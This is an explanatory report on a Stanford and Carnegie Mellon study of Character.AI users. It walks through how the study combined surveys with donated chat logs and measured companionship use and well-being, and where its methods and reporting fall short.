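# How a Stanford study combined surveys with donated chat logs to relate AI companionship to well-being

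## The study and the question it asked

An AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to for company, as they might with a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write fluent replies, have made these chatbots far more convincing, and millions of people now use them. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a study by researchers at Stanford University and Carnegie Mellon University published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, examines the link between using these chatbots and how well people feel their lives are going. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the chatbot service Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated records of their conversations.

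### Character.AI and what people do there

Character.AI is a website and app where people create chatbots and talk to ones made by others. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company in 2021. To make a character, a user describes its personality and writes its opening message, and can then publish it for anyone to chat with. Many characters imitate celebrities, historical figures or characters from games and television series. Each conversation opens with the character's greeting, so the researchers defined a session as one conversation with one chatbot, starting from that greeting.

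Many people came to Character.AI for entertainment, role-play and companionship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In role-play, the user and the chatbot each play a part and take turns writing a scene. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit posts and 2,468 user-written character descriptions, and found that intimate or romantic role-play and stories in fictional settings were prominent uses. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) describes gamer boyfriends who pay more attention to the screen than to the user, and many school romances that have yet to begin. Other characters cast the user as a transgender person coming out, or as an autistic person whose partner offers comfort during a meltdown. Some users may have nowhere else to share such experiences.

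The conversations that participants donated to the Stanford study vary in the same way. Among the summaries in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, one user tells a chatbot about a difficult childhood and neglectful parents. Another treats the chatbot as a therapist and talks about depression, and a third argues with one about the evolution of metal music. In another conversation, a prince and a goblin girl who have swapped bodies talk romantically about their feelings and responsibilities. That could be companionship, entertainment, or some of each. Cases like it are common on the platform and cause a good part of the study's difficulty.

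The study describes Character.AI only up to January 2025, when its data end. Since then, parents in several states have sued the company, alleging that its chatbots harmed their children, and in November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s talk to its chatbots (everyone in the study was an adult). It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that it had more than 20 million monthly users at the time, though Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* gave a lower figure. The company has since announced a buyer that intends to keep the platform running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), and a court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

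### The authors and their definition of companionship

The study comes from the lab of Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford. Yutong Zhang, a research assistant there, and Dora Zhao, a doctoral student, gathered the survey data, according to *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2026). The other two authors are Jeffrey Hancock, who studies communication at Stanford, and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon, who has written about the social effects of the internet since the 1990s. The group posted a preprint, a version made public before journal publication, in June 2025 and had reached a fifth version by May 2026. The journal article followed in August 2026, and the institute announced it on the 4th.

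The study based its categories of use on the work of Petter Bae Brandtzaeg and Asbjørn Følstad, who in 2017 sorted people's reasons for using chatbots into productivity, entertainment, social or relational purposes, and curiosity. It calls the social or relational kind "companionship use" and defines it as interaction with emotional, interpersonal or affective engagement. In the questionnaire, the option for companionship use described chatbots as "a personal, human-like means of interaction with social value". The option also covered people who use chatbots to strengthen their dealings with other people, so someone who uses a chatbot to rehearse a difficult talk with their sister could tick the same box as someone who is in love with a chatbot.

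The study uses the word "companionship" with a reservation, because the word normally implies two parties who are there for each other, and that may not be true with a chatbot. In the study, the term describes how a person uses the chatbot, without any claim about what, if anything, the chatbot gives back as a friend would.

### Compensation or substitution

If people with few friends are the most likely to seek company from a chatbot, two quite different theories could describe what happens next, and both are older than chatbots.

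Under the social compensation hypothesis, a chatbot partly makes up for missing social contact. Someone with nobody to confide in can confide in the chatbot, and so feels better than an equally isolated person who doesn't use one. People with plenty of friends benefit less because they already have people to confide in.

The more pessimistic social substitution hypothesis holds that chatbots take the place of human contact without doing the same good. A closely related idea is social displacement, which *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes as the possibility that time spent on a technology can replace opportunities for people to be with one another. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) adds that because human relationships are reciprocal, a person who turns to a chatbot may also become less available to friends, who then lose some company too.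 Both papers trace displacement to a 1998 article about the internet whose first author, Robert Kraut, is also an author of the Character.AI study.

The Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers use "substitution" to mean that heavy engagement with chatbots may weaken the benefit people draw from their offline relationships, without necessarily raising their overall well-being. Someone could keep the same six friends but get less out of those friendships. This differs slightly from displacement, in which chatbot use takes away time spent with other people. The researchers measured offline contact by the number of relatives and friends a participant could talk to about private matters, and that number can stay the same even if the participant sees them less often. The study is therefore better suited to testing substitution than displacement.

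A finding that lonelier people use chatbots for companionship more often would not settle the matter. Both accounts start with lonely people turning to chatbots, and they differ on what happens to those people afterwards.

### Why the authors wanted both a survey and chat logs

Researchers mostly have to measure well-being by asking people about it. Questionnaires work for that, but people's answers about what they use chatbots for depend on memory, honesty and how they like to see themselves. It may be easier to tick "entertainment" than to tell a stranger that a chatbot is one's closest friend. Participants also had to choose a single main reason, so someone who used a chatbot for both stories and comfort had to leave one out. Just under 12% chose companionship as their main reason, yet slightly more than half used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship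 themselves, as Stanford HAI reported.

Chat logs avoid part of this problem because they record what the person actually typed. But they don't reliably show how the person's life is going, since misery in a log can belong to a character. Two users may have nearly identical logs, both full of heartbreak with the same fictional vampire, when one is a cheerful romance writer and the other was crying while typing.

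The researchers had both kinds of data from the same people, so they could relate a person's well-being score to what that person had done on the platform as well as to what they said they did there. This is a real but partial gain, because only a minority of participants donated chats, and they chose which conversations to share. The well-being score also comes from the questionnaire in every analysis, so even the results from the logs depend partly on self-report.

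### How to read the regressions

Most of the study's results are regression coefficients, which an invented example can explain. In it, 400 people rate their sleep from 1 to 7, and half of them drink coffee in the evening. The coffee drinkers average 4.5 and the others 5.0.

A regression fits an equation that predicts one quantity from others. Here the equation would be sleep = 5.0 − 0.5 × coffee, where coffee is 1 for the drinkers and 0 for everybody else. The −0.5 is the coefficient, the difference in predicted sleep for a one-unit difference in coffee.

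A different sample of 400 people would have given a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, here perhaps −0.75 to −0.25. If someone repeated the whole survey many times and recalculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This interval excludes zero, so sampling luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The p-value, often reported next to a coefficient, is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true difference were zero. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

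Now add a fact about the 400 people: some of them work nights.

| Average sleep rating (invented) | No evening coffee | Evening coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Day workers | 5.2 (160 people) | 5.0 (100 people) |
| Night workers | 4.2 (40 people) | 4.0 (100 people) |
| Everyone | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Among both day workers and night workers, the gap between drinkers and non-drinkers is only 0.2. Most of the original half-point gap arose because night workers sleep badly anyway and also drink more coffee. Once the regression includes night work as a second predictor, the coefficient for coffee shrinks to −0.2. "Holding other things constant" means comparing people in this way, with others who are alike on the other variables in the equation. With 400 people, the new interval might run from −0.45 to 0.05, which includes zero, so the result would no longer be statistically significant. A regression can only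 hold constant what somebody measured. If anxious people sleep badly and also drink coffee at night, and nobody asked about anxiety, then the −0.2 is wrong too, and the output won't show the error.

Researchers add an interaction term to a regression when the gap differs between groups. If coffee drinkers instead had sleep ratings 0.1 lower than non-drinkers among day workers and 0.6 lower among night workers, a single coffee coefficient could not describe both groups. The regression would need an extra term, coffee multiplied by night work, with a coefficient of −0.5, which is the additional drop for people who both drink coffee and work nights. When the second variable is a scale, such as hours of night work, the interaction coefficient gives the change in the coffee gap for each step up that scale.

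The same −0.5 also means that the gap between night and day workers is half a point wider among coffee drinkers than among people who don't drink coffee. Both descriptions are correct, because an interaction does not show which variable changes the effect of the other.

The compensation and substitution hypotheses both predict a negative interaction between chatbot use and a person's offline network. Compensation implies that chatbot use should be more strongly associated with better well-being the fewer confidants a person has. Under substitution, the benefit associated with having confidants should shrink the more a person uses chatbots. A negative interaction alone therefore does not show which hypothesis is right. One also has to check whether isolated people who rely on chatbots are doing better than equally isolated people who do not.

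### The result, and the limit of a single survey

People who used the chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. This held for all three ways of identifying companionship use, after controlling for intensity of use, age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform. The coefficient was −0.48 for people who named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots. When companionship use was identified this way, the gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively or felt more comfortable disclosing personal matters to them. There was no sign that companionship use made up for having few people to talk to offline.

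All of these are associations, because the study measured everyone only once. Lower well-being among companionship users could mean that the chatbots made people feel worse. It could equally mean that people who already felt bad went looking for company, or that something unmeasured, such as a recent bereavement, led to both. The researchers write that they cannot establish causality, but some of the publicity was less careful. The summary at the top of Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes people with small offline networks as feeling "more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but a single survey cannot show that their loneliness increased afterward. To test for cause and effect, the researchers suggest following users over time, or randomly assigning people to use chatbots for companionship or for something else.

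## How participants were recruited and chats were donated

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who reported the study in the preprint *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They used its filters to reach native English speakers in the United States who used Character.AI, and 2,836 people enrolled. To be eligible, a person had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three different chatbots. Half of the enrollees (1,417) met both conditions. Of these, 1,131 finished the survey and 237 also donated chats, so the chat analysis included about one in twelve of the people who enrolled.

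The eligibility conditions excluded people who had opened the app once and forgotten about it. They also excluded anyone who had spent two years talking to a single chatbot, which might be the clearest case of companionship. People who had quit Character.AI are probably missing too, because recruitment was aimed at active users. Some may have left because the chatbots made them miserable, and others because they had made friends and lost interest, so it is hard to guess how their absence affects the results.

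Participants received $4 for a survey that took about ten minutes and another $20 for donating chats. These payments total $4,524 for all 1,131 questionnaires and $4,740 for the 237 donations (own calculation, excluding Prolific's fees).

Men made up 48.5% of the sample, women 46.2% and non-binary people 4.8%. Everyone was at least 18, and about three quarters were 35 or younger. Roughly 60% were in a romantic relationship. Half had used Character.AI for more than a year, 34.3% for between three months and a year, and only 15.8% for less than three months, so the study provides little evidence about how the first weeks of chatbot use affect people. Without a comparable group of people who don't use chatbots, the researchers could not check whether their participants were already lonelier or unhappier than other Americans.

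### How a donation worked

The researchers wrote a Chrome extension to collect the chats. Donors used it to export their Character.AI conversations as JSON (a structured text format) to their own computers. They could then review the conversations and redact anything they wanted to keep private before uploading the file at the end of the survey.

According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the extension did all of this on the donor's device and sent no raw chats to outside servers. The uploaded files went to secure institutional servers that only the study's authors could access. The researchers summarised each session on their own server with Llama 3-70B, a Meta language model that anyone can download, and told it to leave out names and locations. They then sent the summaries to OpenAI's GPT-4o for sorting.

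Some people had good reason to want this protection. In one donated conversation, the user discusses making and selling methamphetamine, apparently from personal experience.

According to the preprint, the researchers also collected no personally identifiable information. This claim is more plausible for the questionnaire than for the chats. Llama's instructions for finding self-disclosure list age and location among the details to look for and include a slot for the user's name. Redaction was optional, so donors who removed nothing may also have shared stories about other people, such as a sister or an ex-boyfriend, who never agreed to take part.

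The chat measure, the share of a donor's sessions that the models labelled as companionship, also depends on which conversations the donor chose to share. Suppose a donor had 20 sessions, eight of them companionship, so the measure should be 40%. If the donor withheld five of those eight out of embarrassment, the file would contain 15 sessions, three of them companionship, and the measure would drop to 20%. People are probably more embarrassed by romantic conversations with chatbots than by arguments about music, so the measure is more likely to be too low than too high.

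Withheld chats could have biased the study's main result in either direction. The link between companionship and low well-being would look too weak in the logs if the unhappiest companionship users withheld the most, and too strong if the happiest did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the donated chats may be a selective record, but they could not see what was missing.

They also acknowledge that the procedure favoured people who are comfortable with technology. Donors had to install a browser extension, then find and upload a file in an unfamiliar format. Chrome doesn't run extensions on phones, so someone who only used the Character.AI app would have had to log in on a computer first.

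### How much the donors gave

The 237 donors provided 4,664 sessions containing 464,687 messages, an average of about 20 sessions per donor and 100 messages per session (own calculation). A handful of very active people could account for much of the total. This has less effect on the chat measure because it is a percentage for each donor, so someone with 300 sessions counts no more than someone with three. But the measure is crude for someone with three sessions, who can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

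The sessions are long compared with those on other chatbots. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated ChatGPT histories, reports averages of 1.7 to 6.0 turns per conversation. If the Character.AI count includes the chatbots' replies, a typical session there had about 50 exchanges. A role-play can continue in the same thread for weeks, far longer than the minute or less that a question about a recipe usually takes.

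The donated chats date from 23 November 2022 to 25 January 2025, but the survey asked people how they felt when they filled it in. Someone who was lonely and chatted heavily in 2023 but was happy by 2025 would score high on both the chat measure and well-being. Character.AI may also have changed its models or moderation during those two years. The researchers had no access to the company's records, so they could not tell whether a change in the chats came from the users or from the platform.

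Anyone who reads about the study will come across two sets of counts. The first preprint gave one set and the final version another:

| | First preprint | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 244 | 237 |
| Sessions | 4,363 | 4,664 |
| Messages | 413,509 | 464,687 |
| Sessions per donor (own calculation) | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| Messages per session (own calculation) | 94.8 | 99.6 |

Between the two versions, the study lost seven donors but gained 301 sessions (7%) and 51,178 messages (12%). Since removing donors cannot add chats, the researchers must also have recovered material they had first left out or changed how they processed the files. Neither the preprint's methods section nor the supplement's account of the donations explains the change. The increase is modest, but a sentence of explanation would have been useful.

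Stanford University's August 2026 news story still used the older number, reporting that 244 participants had donated "complete chat transcripts". The published results are based on 237 donors, who could each choose how much of their transcripts to share.

### Who chose to donate

About 21% of the people who finished the survey donated chats. To find out how donors differed from the rest, the researchers used a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. It works with odds, the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. The overall odds of donating were 237 to 894, or about 0.27. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the number by which the odds are multiplied when that predictor goes up by one unit.

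| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds ratio (own calculation) | 95% interval (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being single | 0.40 | 1.49 | 1.09 to 2.05 |
| Willingness to disclose | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1.22 to 1.77 |
| Time on the platform | 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.09 to 1.52 |
| Offline network | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.93 to 1.31 |
| Companionship as main reason | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 to 1.55 |
| Well-being score | −0.19 | 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
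| Intensity | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.68 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For a person with a 21% chance of donating, one more unit of willingness to disclose would raise the chance to about 28%, and one more unit of intensity would lower it to about 13% (own calculation). The published table does not give the units, but judging by the interval widths, one unit is probably a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) for disclosure, intensity and time on the platform, and one point on the seven-point scale for well-being.

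It makes sense that people who are comfortable telling a chatbot about their private lives are also more willing to show the chats to a researcher. The result for intensity is more surprising, and the supplement is inconsistent about it. The researchers write in the text that donors had "higher interaction intensity", but the coefficient in the table is negative, and the table's caption lists higher intensity among the factors that made donation less likely.

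The table is almost certainly right. An earlier version of the preprint gives an average intensity of −0.25 for donors and 0.07 for non-donors. The researchers had rescaled every item on the intensity scale to average zero across the whole sample, so the two groups combined should also average zero. With 244 donors and 887 non-donors, they do. If the labels were swapped, the overall average would be about −0.18 (own calculation). The mistake goes back to the first preprint, where the caption also described donors as more intense users, next to a coefficient of −0.618. By the journal supplement, the researchers had corrected the caption but not the sentence.

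The same comparison of averages, which still uses the 244 donors of the earlier version, includes some differences that the regression in the supplement leaves out:

| | Donors | Non-donors |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 28.0 | 31.4 |
| Single | 52.7% | 37.0% |
| Non-binary | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Main reason: entertainment | 65.8% | 30.3% |
| Main reason: productivity | 13.5% | 47.7% |
| Main reason: companionship | 12.7% | 11.6% |
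| Average willingness to disclose (1 to 7) | 5.14 | 5.06 |
| Average well-being score (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 4.90 |

Donors and non-donors were about equally likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, which is reassuring for a study of companionship. But they differed greatly in how often they named entertainment or productivity. The regression in the supplement doesn't show this difference because it groups together all reasons other than companionship.

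Donors and non-donors were about equally willing to disclose on average, although willingness to disclose clearly predicted donation in the regression. This is probably because people who use chatbots intensively also tend to be more willing to confide in them. Intensive use made people less likely to donate, while willingness to confide made them more likely to, so the two effects roughly cancel out in the averages.

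The gap in well-being is 0.54 points, slightly more than the 0.48-point gap in the study's main result, although only the latter is adjusted for other variables. The donated chats come from an unhappier group than the survey as a whole. Money may partly explain this. People who are short of cash have more reason to accept $20 for their chats and may also be less satisfied with their lives, but the published survey questions don't include income. The researchers tried to correct the chat results for differences between donors and non-donors with a selection model. Even with that correction, the other 894 participants may have talked to chatbots about different things.

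The donors were less intense users than the non-donors, perhaps because people who are very attached to a chatbot are more protective of those conversations. Some non-donors may also not have been regular users of Character.AI. The researchers could confirm use only for the donors, while everyone else just had to report using the platform to qualify for the $4. Nearly half of the non-donors gave productivity as their main reason for using it, which is odd for a service built around fictional characters.

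A few of the written answers in the supplement also look strange. Asked how chatbots had improved their own life, one participant wrote, in part, "Some users employ chatbots as virtual assistants", which reads more like a chatbot's answer than a person's. This evidence is weak. Some people may well do their homework with a chatbot that plays a wizard, and *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) concluded that most participants in online studies don't submit AI-assisted answers.

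### How other studies have collected chats

Donors don't always differ this much from the people who decline. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* used ChatGPT histories the researchers already had to compare 425 people who made a further donation when asked with 342 who did not. The donors had started a median of 0.252 conversations a day and the non-donors 0.259, and both groups had sent a median of 1.18 messages a day. Their own estimates of how often they used ChatGPT were also similar.

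More than half of that group donated, compared with 21% in the Stanford study. But its members had already shared their ChatGPT histories once, so the most private people had presumably dropped out beforehand. Sharing a ChatGPT history is also different from sharing romantic role-play.

*Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026) describes an even smaller request. In this experiment in Switzerland, 205 people tried a chatbot for civic questions and then decided whether to donate the questions they had just typed. They had little reason to be ashamed of these questions, so the donation rate from a study like this would be a poor guide to how many people will share two years of conversations with an AI boyfriend.

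*Bowling with ChatGPT* used a method that gave donors less choice over what to share. European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data that a company holds about them. Participants requested their ChatGPT data under this law and passed it on to the researchers. They had to include their conversations, but other material, such as uploaded files, was optional. This gave the researchers a fuller record, with the time of each message and the model that wrote the reply. However, the data could also contain names, phone numbers and email addresses, and people who wanted to hold back a few conversations may have chosen not to take part. The Stanford researchers' method probably attracted some of those people, but the researchers couldn't know what they held back.

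The possibility that donors left out some chats matters most when checking the survey answers. Participants reported how much time they had spent on Character.AI per day in the past week, choosing from six options that ranged from less than 10 minutes to more than three hours. The donated chats could in principle be used to check those answers, but the supplement reports no such comparison, and it would have been difficult to interpret. If a donor reported two hours a day but donated only half an hour of chat per day, they may have overestimated their use or left out three quarters of their chats.

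Even a complete history from one service would miss part of what people do with chatbots. Of 408 eligible donors in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 312 used at least one AI service besides ChatGPT, and Character.AI was among those they named. If someone role-plays on Character.AI and talks to ChatGPT about their divorce, the Stanford logs would include only the role-play.

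## What the survey measured

The researchers asked people what they used chatbots for and gave them four scales, each a set of related questions whose answers are combined into one number per person. The scales covered well-being, intensity of chatbot use, willingness to disclose personal matters to chatbots, and offline network. Each scale's questions cover something slightly different from what its name suggests.

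### The well-being score

Participants rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the well-being score is the average of the six ratings. Two statements describe something bad, so the researchers reversed those answers, turning a 7 into a 1, a 6 into a 2 and so on. The table shows how an invented respondent who is fairly content but lonely would be scored. The last two columns give the results for all participants, taken from the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

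| Statement | Invented answer | Points | Sample mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with my life | 5 | 5 | 4.99 | 1.66 |
| I feel good most of the time | 5 | 5 | 4.94 | 1.65 |
| I feel bad most of the time (reversed) | 3 | 5 | 4.57 | 1.78 |
| I feel lonely (reversed) | 6 | 2 | 4.20 | 1.87 |
| There are people who give me support and encouragement | 6 | 6 | 5.52 | 1.33 |
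| I feel a sense of belonging in my community | 3 | 3 | 4.52 | 1.71 |

The respondent's points add up to 26, so her score is 26 divided by 6, or 4.33. If she had answered 2 instead of 6 to the statement about loneliness, her score would be 5.00.

The supplement gives no mean or standard deviation for the overall score, but both can be calculated from the figures for the six statements. The mean is the average of the six means, 4.79 (own calculation). This assumes that the published means for the two negative statements are already reverse-scored, which is almost certainly true because the averages for donors and non-donors in the earlier version of the preprint combine to 4.78.

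The standard deviation takes one more step, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. Alpha normally lies between 0 and 1, and it is higher when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. For k items, the formula is:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Participants' average scores across the six items had a standard deviation of 1.32 (own calculation). The item variances, which are the squared standard deviations, add up to 16.84. Combined with the reported alpha of 0.88, this implies a variance of about 63.1 for the total score. The square root of that is 7.95, and dividing by 6 gives the standard deviation of the average. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about two thirds of participants scored between 3.5 and 6.1.

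The researchers call their regression coefficients "standardized", which usually means that the outcome is in standard deviations. But the intercepts, the predicted scores when every predictor is zero, are around 4.5 in the main well-being regressions, which only makes sense if well-being stayed on its 1-to-7 scale. The coefficient of −0.48 for people who named companionship as their main reason is therefore a gap of about half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations (own calculation).

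### Social connection is part of the outcome

The six statements come from a longer questionnaire. In *The Development and Validation of Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving (CIT)*, Su, Tay and Diener presented 54 statements covering 18 aspects of a good life, with three for each. In *Mindsets Matter*, Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2022) cut these to six for a survey of 29,284 Facebook users. They chose the six aspects they thought Facebook was most likely to affect, and the Character.AI study used the same six statements.

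The Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers call the resulting score "subjective well-being". The original inventory uses that heading only for life satisfaction, positive emotions and negative emotions. It lists loneliness, support and belonging under relationships, so half of the score is about a person's connections with others.

Including the relationship statements makes sense because one of the main worries about AI companions is that they isolate people, and a measure without loneliness could miss that. But combining them with statements about life satisfaction makes the results harder to interpret. A gap of 0.48 could mean that companionship users scored about half a point lower on every statement, or that they scored 0.96 lower on the three relationship statements and no lower on the others (own calculation). In the second case, they would be lonelier than other users but just as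 satisfied with their lives. The published tables don't break the result down by statement, though the researchers could easily check this by rerunning the regressions with only the first three statements.

Two of the statements, about having "people who give me support" and belonging in a community, also exclude chatbots if taken literally. Someone who gets a great deal of comfort from a chatbot might feel less lonely and more cheerful, but their answers to these two statements may not reflect that. This makes it somewhat harder for the study to find a benefit from companionship use.

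Still, the two halves of the score overlap more than their headings suggest. In a sample of 1,090 American adults, Su and colleagues found that loneliness had a correlation of 0.73 with negative emotions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Its correlations with support and belonging were weaker, at −0.47 and −0.44. People with plenty of friends can still feel lonely when they are miserable, so the loneliness statement probably reflects mood as well as company.

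### How well six statements can work

Short well-being measures can work well. Su and colleagues also made a ten-item version of their inventory, which had an alpha of 0.90 or more in four samples of adults. When 517 people answered it again after four months, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.83. Scores on the short version also correlated at 0.81 with an established life satisfaction questionnaire and at −0.52 with a depression questionnaire, so people with more symptoms of depression generally scored lower.

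This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the six-item score, because the ten-item version leaves out loneliness and negative emotions and instead has statements about optimism, meaning and accomplishment. Some aspects of the six-item score are also less stable than others. Over the same four months, the correlation was about 0.8 for life satisfaction and positive emotions, 0.71 for loneliness and belonging, and 0.57 for negative emotions. Those figures come from three statements per aspect, while the Character.AI study used one.

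In *The comprehensive inventory of thriving*, Sorgente, Zambelli and colleagues (2021) were more critical. They reviewed five earlier studies of the inventory and gave an Italian translation to 483 people. The aspects overlapped so much that the researchers advised against using the full inventory as it stands and preferred measures that produce a single score. That supports averaging the six statements rather than treating each as a separate measurement. The researchers also objected to alpha because it assumes that every item reflects the underlying quantity equally well.

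Assuming the alpha of 0.88 is accurate, the typical error in one person's score is about 0.46 points (calculated for this report from the standard deviation and alpha). Scores are therefore too rough to support many conclusions about an individual, but random errors of that size largely average out when comparing hundreds of people.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* describes how the statements were chosen slightly wrongly. It says each one had the highest loading, meaning it was the statement most closely tied to the aspect it represents, but the item statistics in *Comprehensive and Brief Inventory of Thriving* contradict this for three of the six. "I feel happy most of the time" had a higher loading than "I feel good most of the time" in all five samples, and belonging to one's state or province had a higher loading than belonging to one's community. For negative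 emotions, a statement about unhappy feelings had a loading at least as high as "I feel bad most of the time." This probably matters little, because the differences were mostly small and a person's community seems more relevant to loneliness than their state.

### Intensity is more than time spent

The intensity scale has seven items and an alpha of 0.86. Two are about behaviour: how much time a person spent on Character.AI per day in the past week, and how many chatbots they feel able to talk to about private matters. The other five are statements that participants rated from 1 to 7. Two of them, that chatbots are part of their everyday activity and part of their daily routine, are nearly the same. The other three are that they are proud to tell people they use chatbots, that they feel out of touch when they haven't used them for a while, and that they would be sorry if chatbots were no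 longer available. Participants agreed most with the last statement, which had a mean rating of 5.01.

The researchers adapted the items from a scale for Facebook use. The University of Michigan says that scale goes beyond frequency and duration to include emotional connectedness and the site's place in daily life. So the mixture is deliberate, but it means a high intensity score doesn't necessarily indicate many hours of use.

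Because the items have different answer options, the researchers' rescaling also gave them all the same standard deviation, so time makes up only a seventh of the score. A man who chats for 20 minutes a day and happily tells everyone would score slightly higher on intensity than one who chats for more than three hours a day and is deeply ashamed of it, if their other answers were the same (own calculation). Pride may also work differently here than it did for Facebook, since people have more reason to hide being in love with a chatbot than having a lot of Facebook friends.

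Earlier critics of the Facebook scale had argued that behaviour and attitudes should be separate. The researchers tested this with a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well people's answers fit an assumed structure. The first structure used one underlying quantity, or factor, to account for all seven items, and the second treated behaviour and attitudes as two factors.

| Measure of fit | One factor | Two factors |
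|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better, at most 1) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The two-factor model fit slightly better. The difference was statistically significant, as even a small one would be with more than a thousand participants, but the RMSEA gives some reason to take it seriously. Only the two-factor model stays within 0.08, the highest value Sorgente and colleagues treat as acceptable.

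The researchers kept a single score anyway. They argue that the improvement was small, the two factors had a correlation of 0.88, and their results were essentially the same either way. These are good reasons to keep the analysis simple, although the supplement doesn't include the regressions with separate scores for behaviour and attitudes.

The mixture also matters because the main regressions hold intensity constant, so they compare companionship users with people who are about as attached to their chatbots. If companionship use makes people more attached, and attachment affects their well-being, the comparison leaves out part of the effect of companionship use.

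### Comfort with sharing personal matters

The willingness scale has seven statements rated from 1 to 7, with an alpha of 0.89. One is "It is easier to disclose personal information to a character chatbot", and others are about feeling less shy, less nervous or less embarrassed. Participants mostly agreed, with an average of 5.07 and a standard deviation of about 1.26 (own calculation, by the same method as for well-being).

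The questionnaire scale measured how easy people found it to confide in chatbots, not what they actually told them. Someone could find chatbots very easy to confide in but use them only for fantasy role-play. The researchers measured disclosure in the donated chats separately, by having a language model label the personal information in each message. Yet the abstract of *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* calls interactions "highly disclosive" based on the questionnaire scale. Stanford University's news story also treats willingness to disclose as disclosure, linking participants who were "more willing to share" personal information to the effects of self-disclosure in human relationships.

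The statements are also comparisons, but they don't specify what the chatbot is being compared with. Most people presumably compared it with other people. Someone who is equally open with everybody, chatbots included, could then get a low score, while a shy person could get a high score without telling the chatbot much. So the scale partly measures how hard someone finds it to open up to people.

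The statement about being more comfortable disclosing to a chatbot "of the opposite gender" fits poorly with the rest, and it had the lowest average, 4.50. Someone who would tell any chatbot anything has reason to disagree with it, and it is unclear how a non-binary participant should answer.

### Counting confidants

To measure participants' offline social networks, the researchers asked how many relatives, and then how many friends, they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. Each question had six options, from none to nine or more, scored 1 to 6. The two scores add up to a total between 2 and 12, and participants averaged 5.73, with a standard deviation of 1.98. The questions come from the Lubben scale, an established measure of social networks.

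The score is based on answer categories, not an exact count of confidants. The supplement lists the options for the matching question about chatbots as none, one, two, three or four, five to eight, and nine or more. If the options for people were the same, someone with two relatives and two friends to confide in would score 6, as would someone with no relatives and eight friends to confide in. The score also doesn't measure how much the confidants help.

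The well-being score includes support, loneliness and belonging, so people with more confidants will tend to score higher almost by definition. A correlation between number of confidants and well-being is therefore weaker evidence for the benefits of friendship than it would be if the outcome were, for example, life satisfaction alone.

The question about confidants is nearly identical to the one about chatbots in the intensity scale. People who confide easily might list more confidants and more chatbots, but intensity and offline network were almost unrelated, with a coefficient of 0.01. Intensity probably overlaps more with willingness to disclose, since having several chatbots to talk to about private matters implies some comfort with disclosure. The researchers don't report the correlation between those two scales.

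Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are shown. Ernala and colleagues tried to reduce this tendency by replacing the well-being statements with questions such as "How lonely do you feel?", but the Character.AI study used statements again. The two reversed well-being items partly offset the tendency. Someone who rates every statement one point too high gains four points and loses two across the six items, which raises their average well-being score by 0.33 (own calculation). Their willingness score rises by a full point because that scale has no reversed items, and their intensity score rises too. The tendency to agree could therefore make people who use chatbots intensively look happier than they are.

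## How use was classified as companionship

The survey scales measured how attached people were to chatbots, but not whether they used them for company. The researchers measured companionship use in three ways, using a multiple-choice question, the words people chose to describe their relationship with chatbots, and the donated chats. The share of people with some sign of companionship use ranged from 12% to 93%, depending on the method.

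An invented example helps explain the difference. Ruth, a 29-year-old donor, mostly uses Character.AI to write a long detective story with a chatbot that plays a police inspector, but she has twice stayed up late telling another character about her mother's illness.

### Choosing one main use

The primary-use measure comes from a single survey question, "What is your primary use for character chatbots?" Participants picked one of five answers: productivity, entertainment, social or relational use, curiosity, or "other". Those who chose social or relational use scored 1, and everyone else scored 0. Ruth picks entertainment because the detective story takes up most of her time, so she scores 0.

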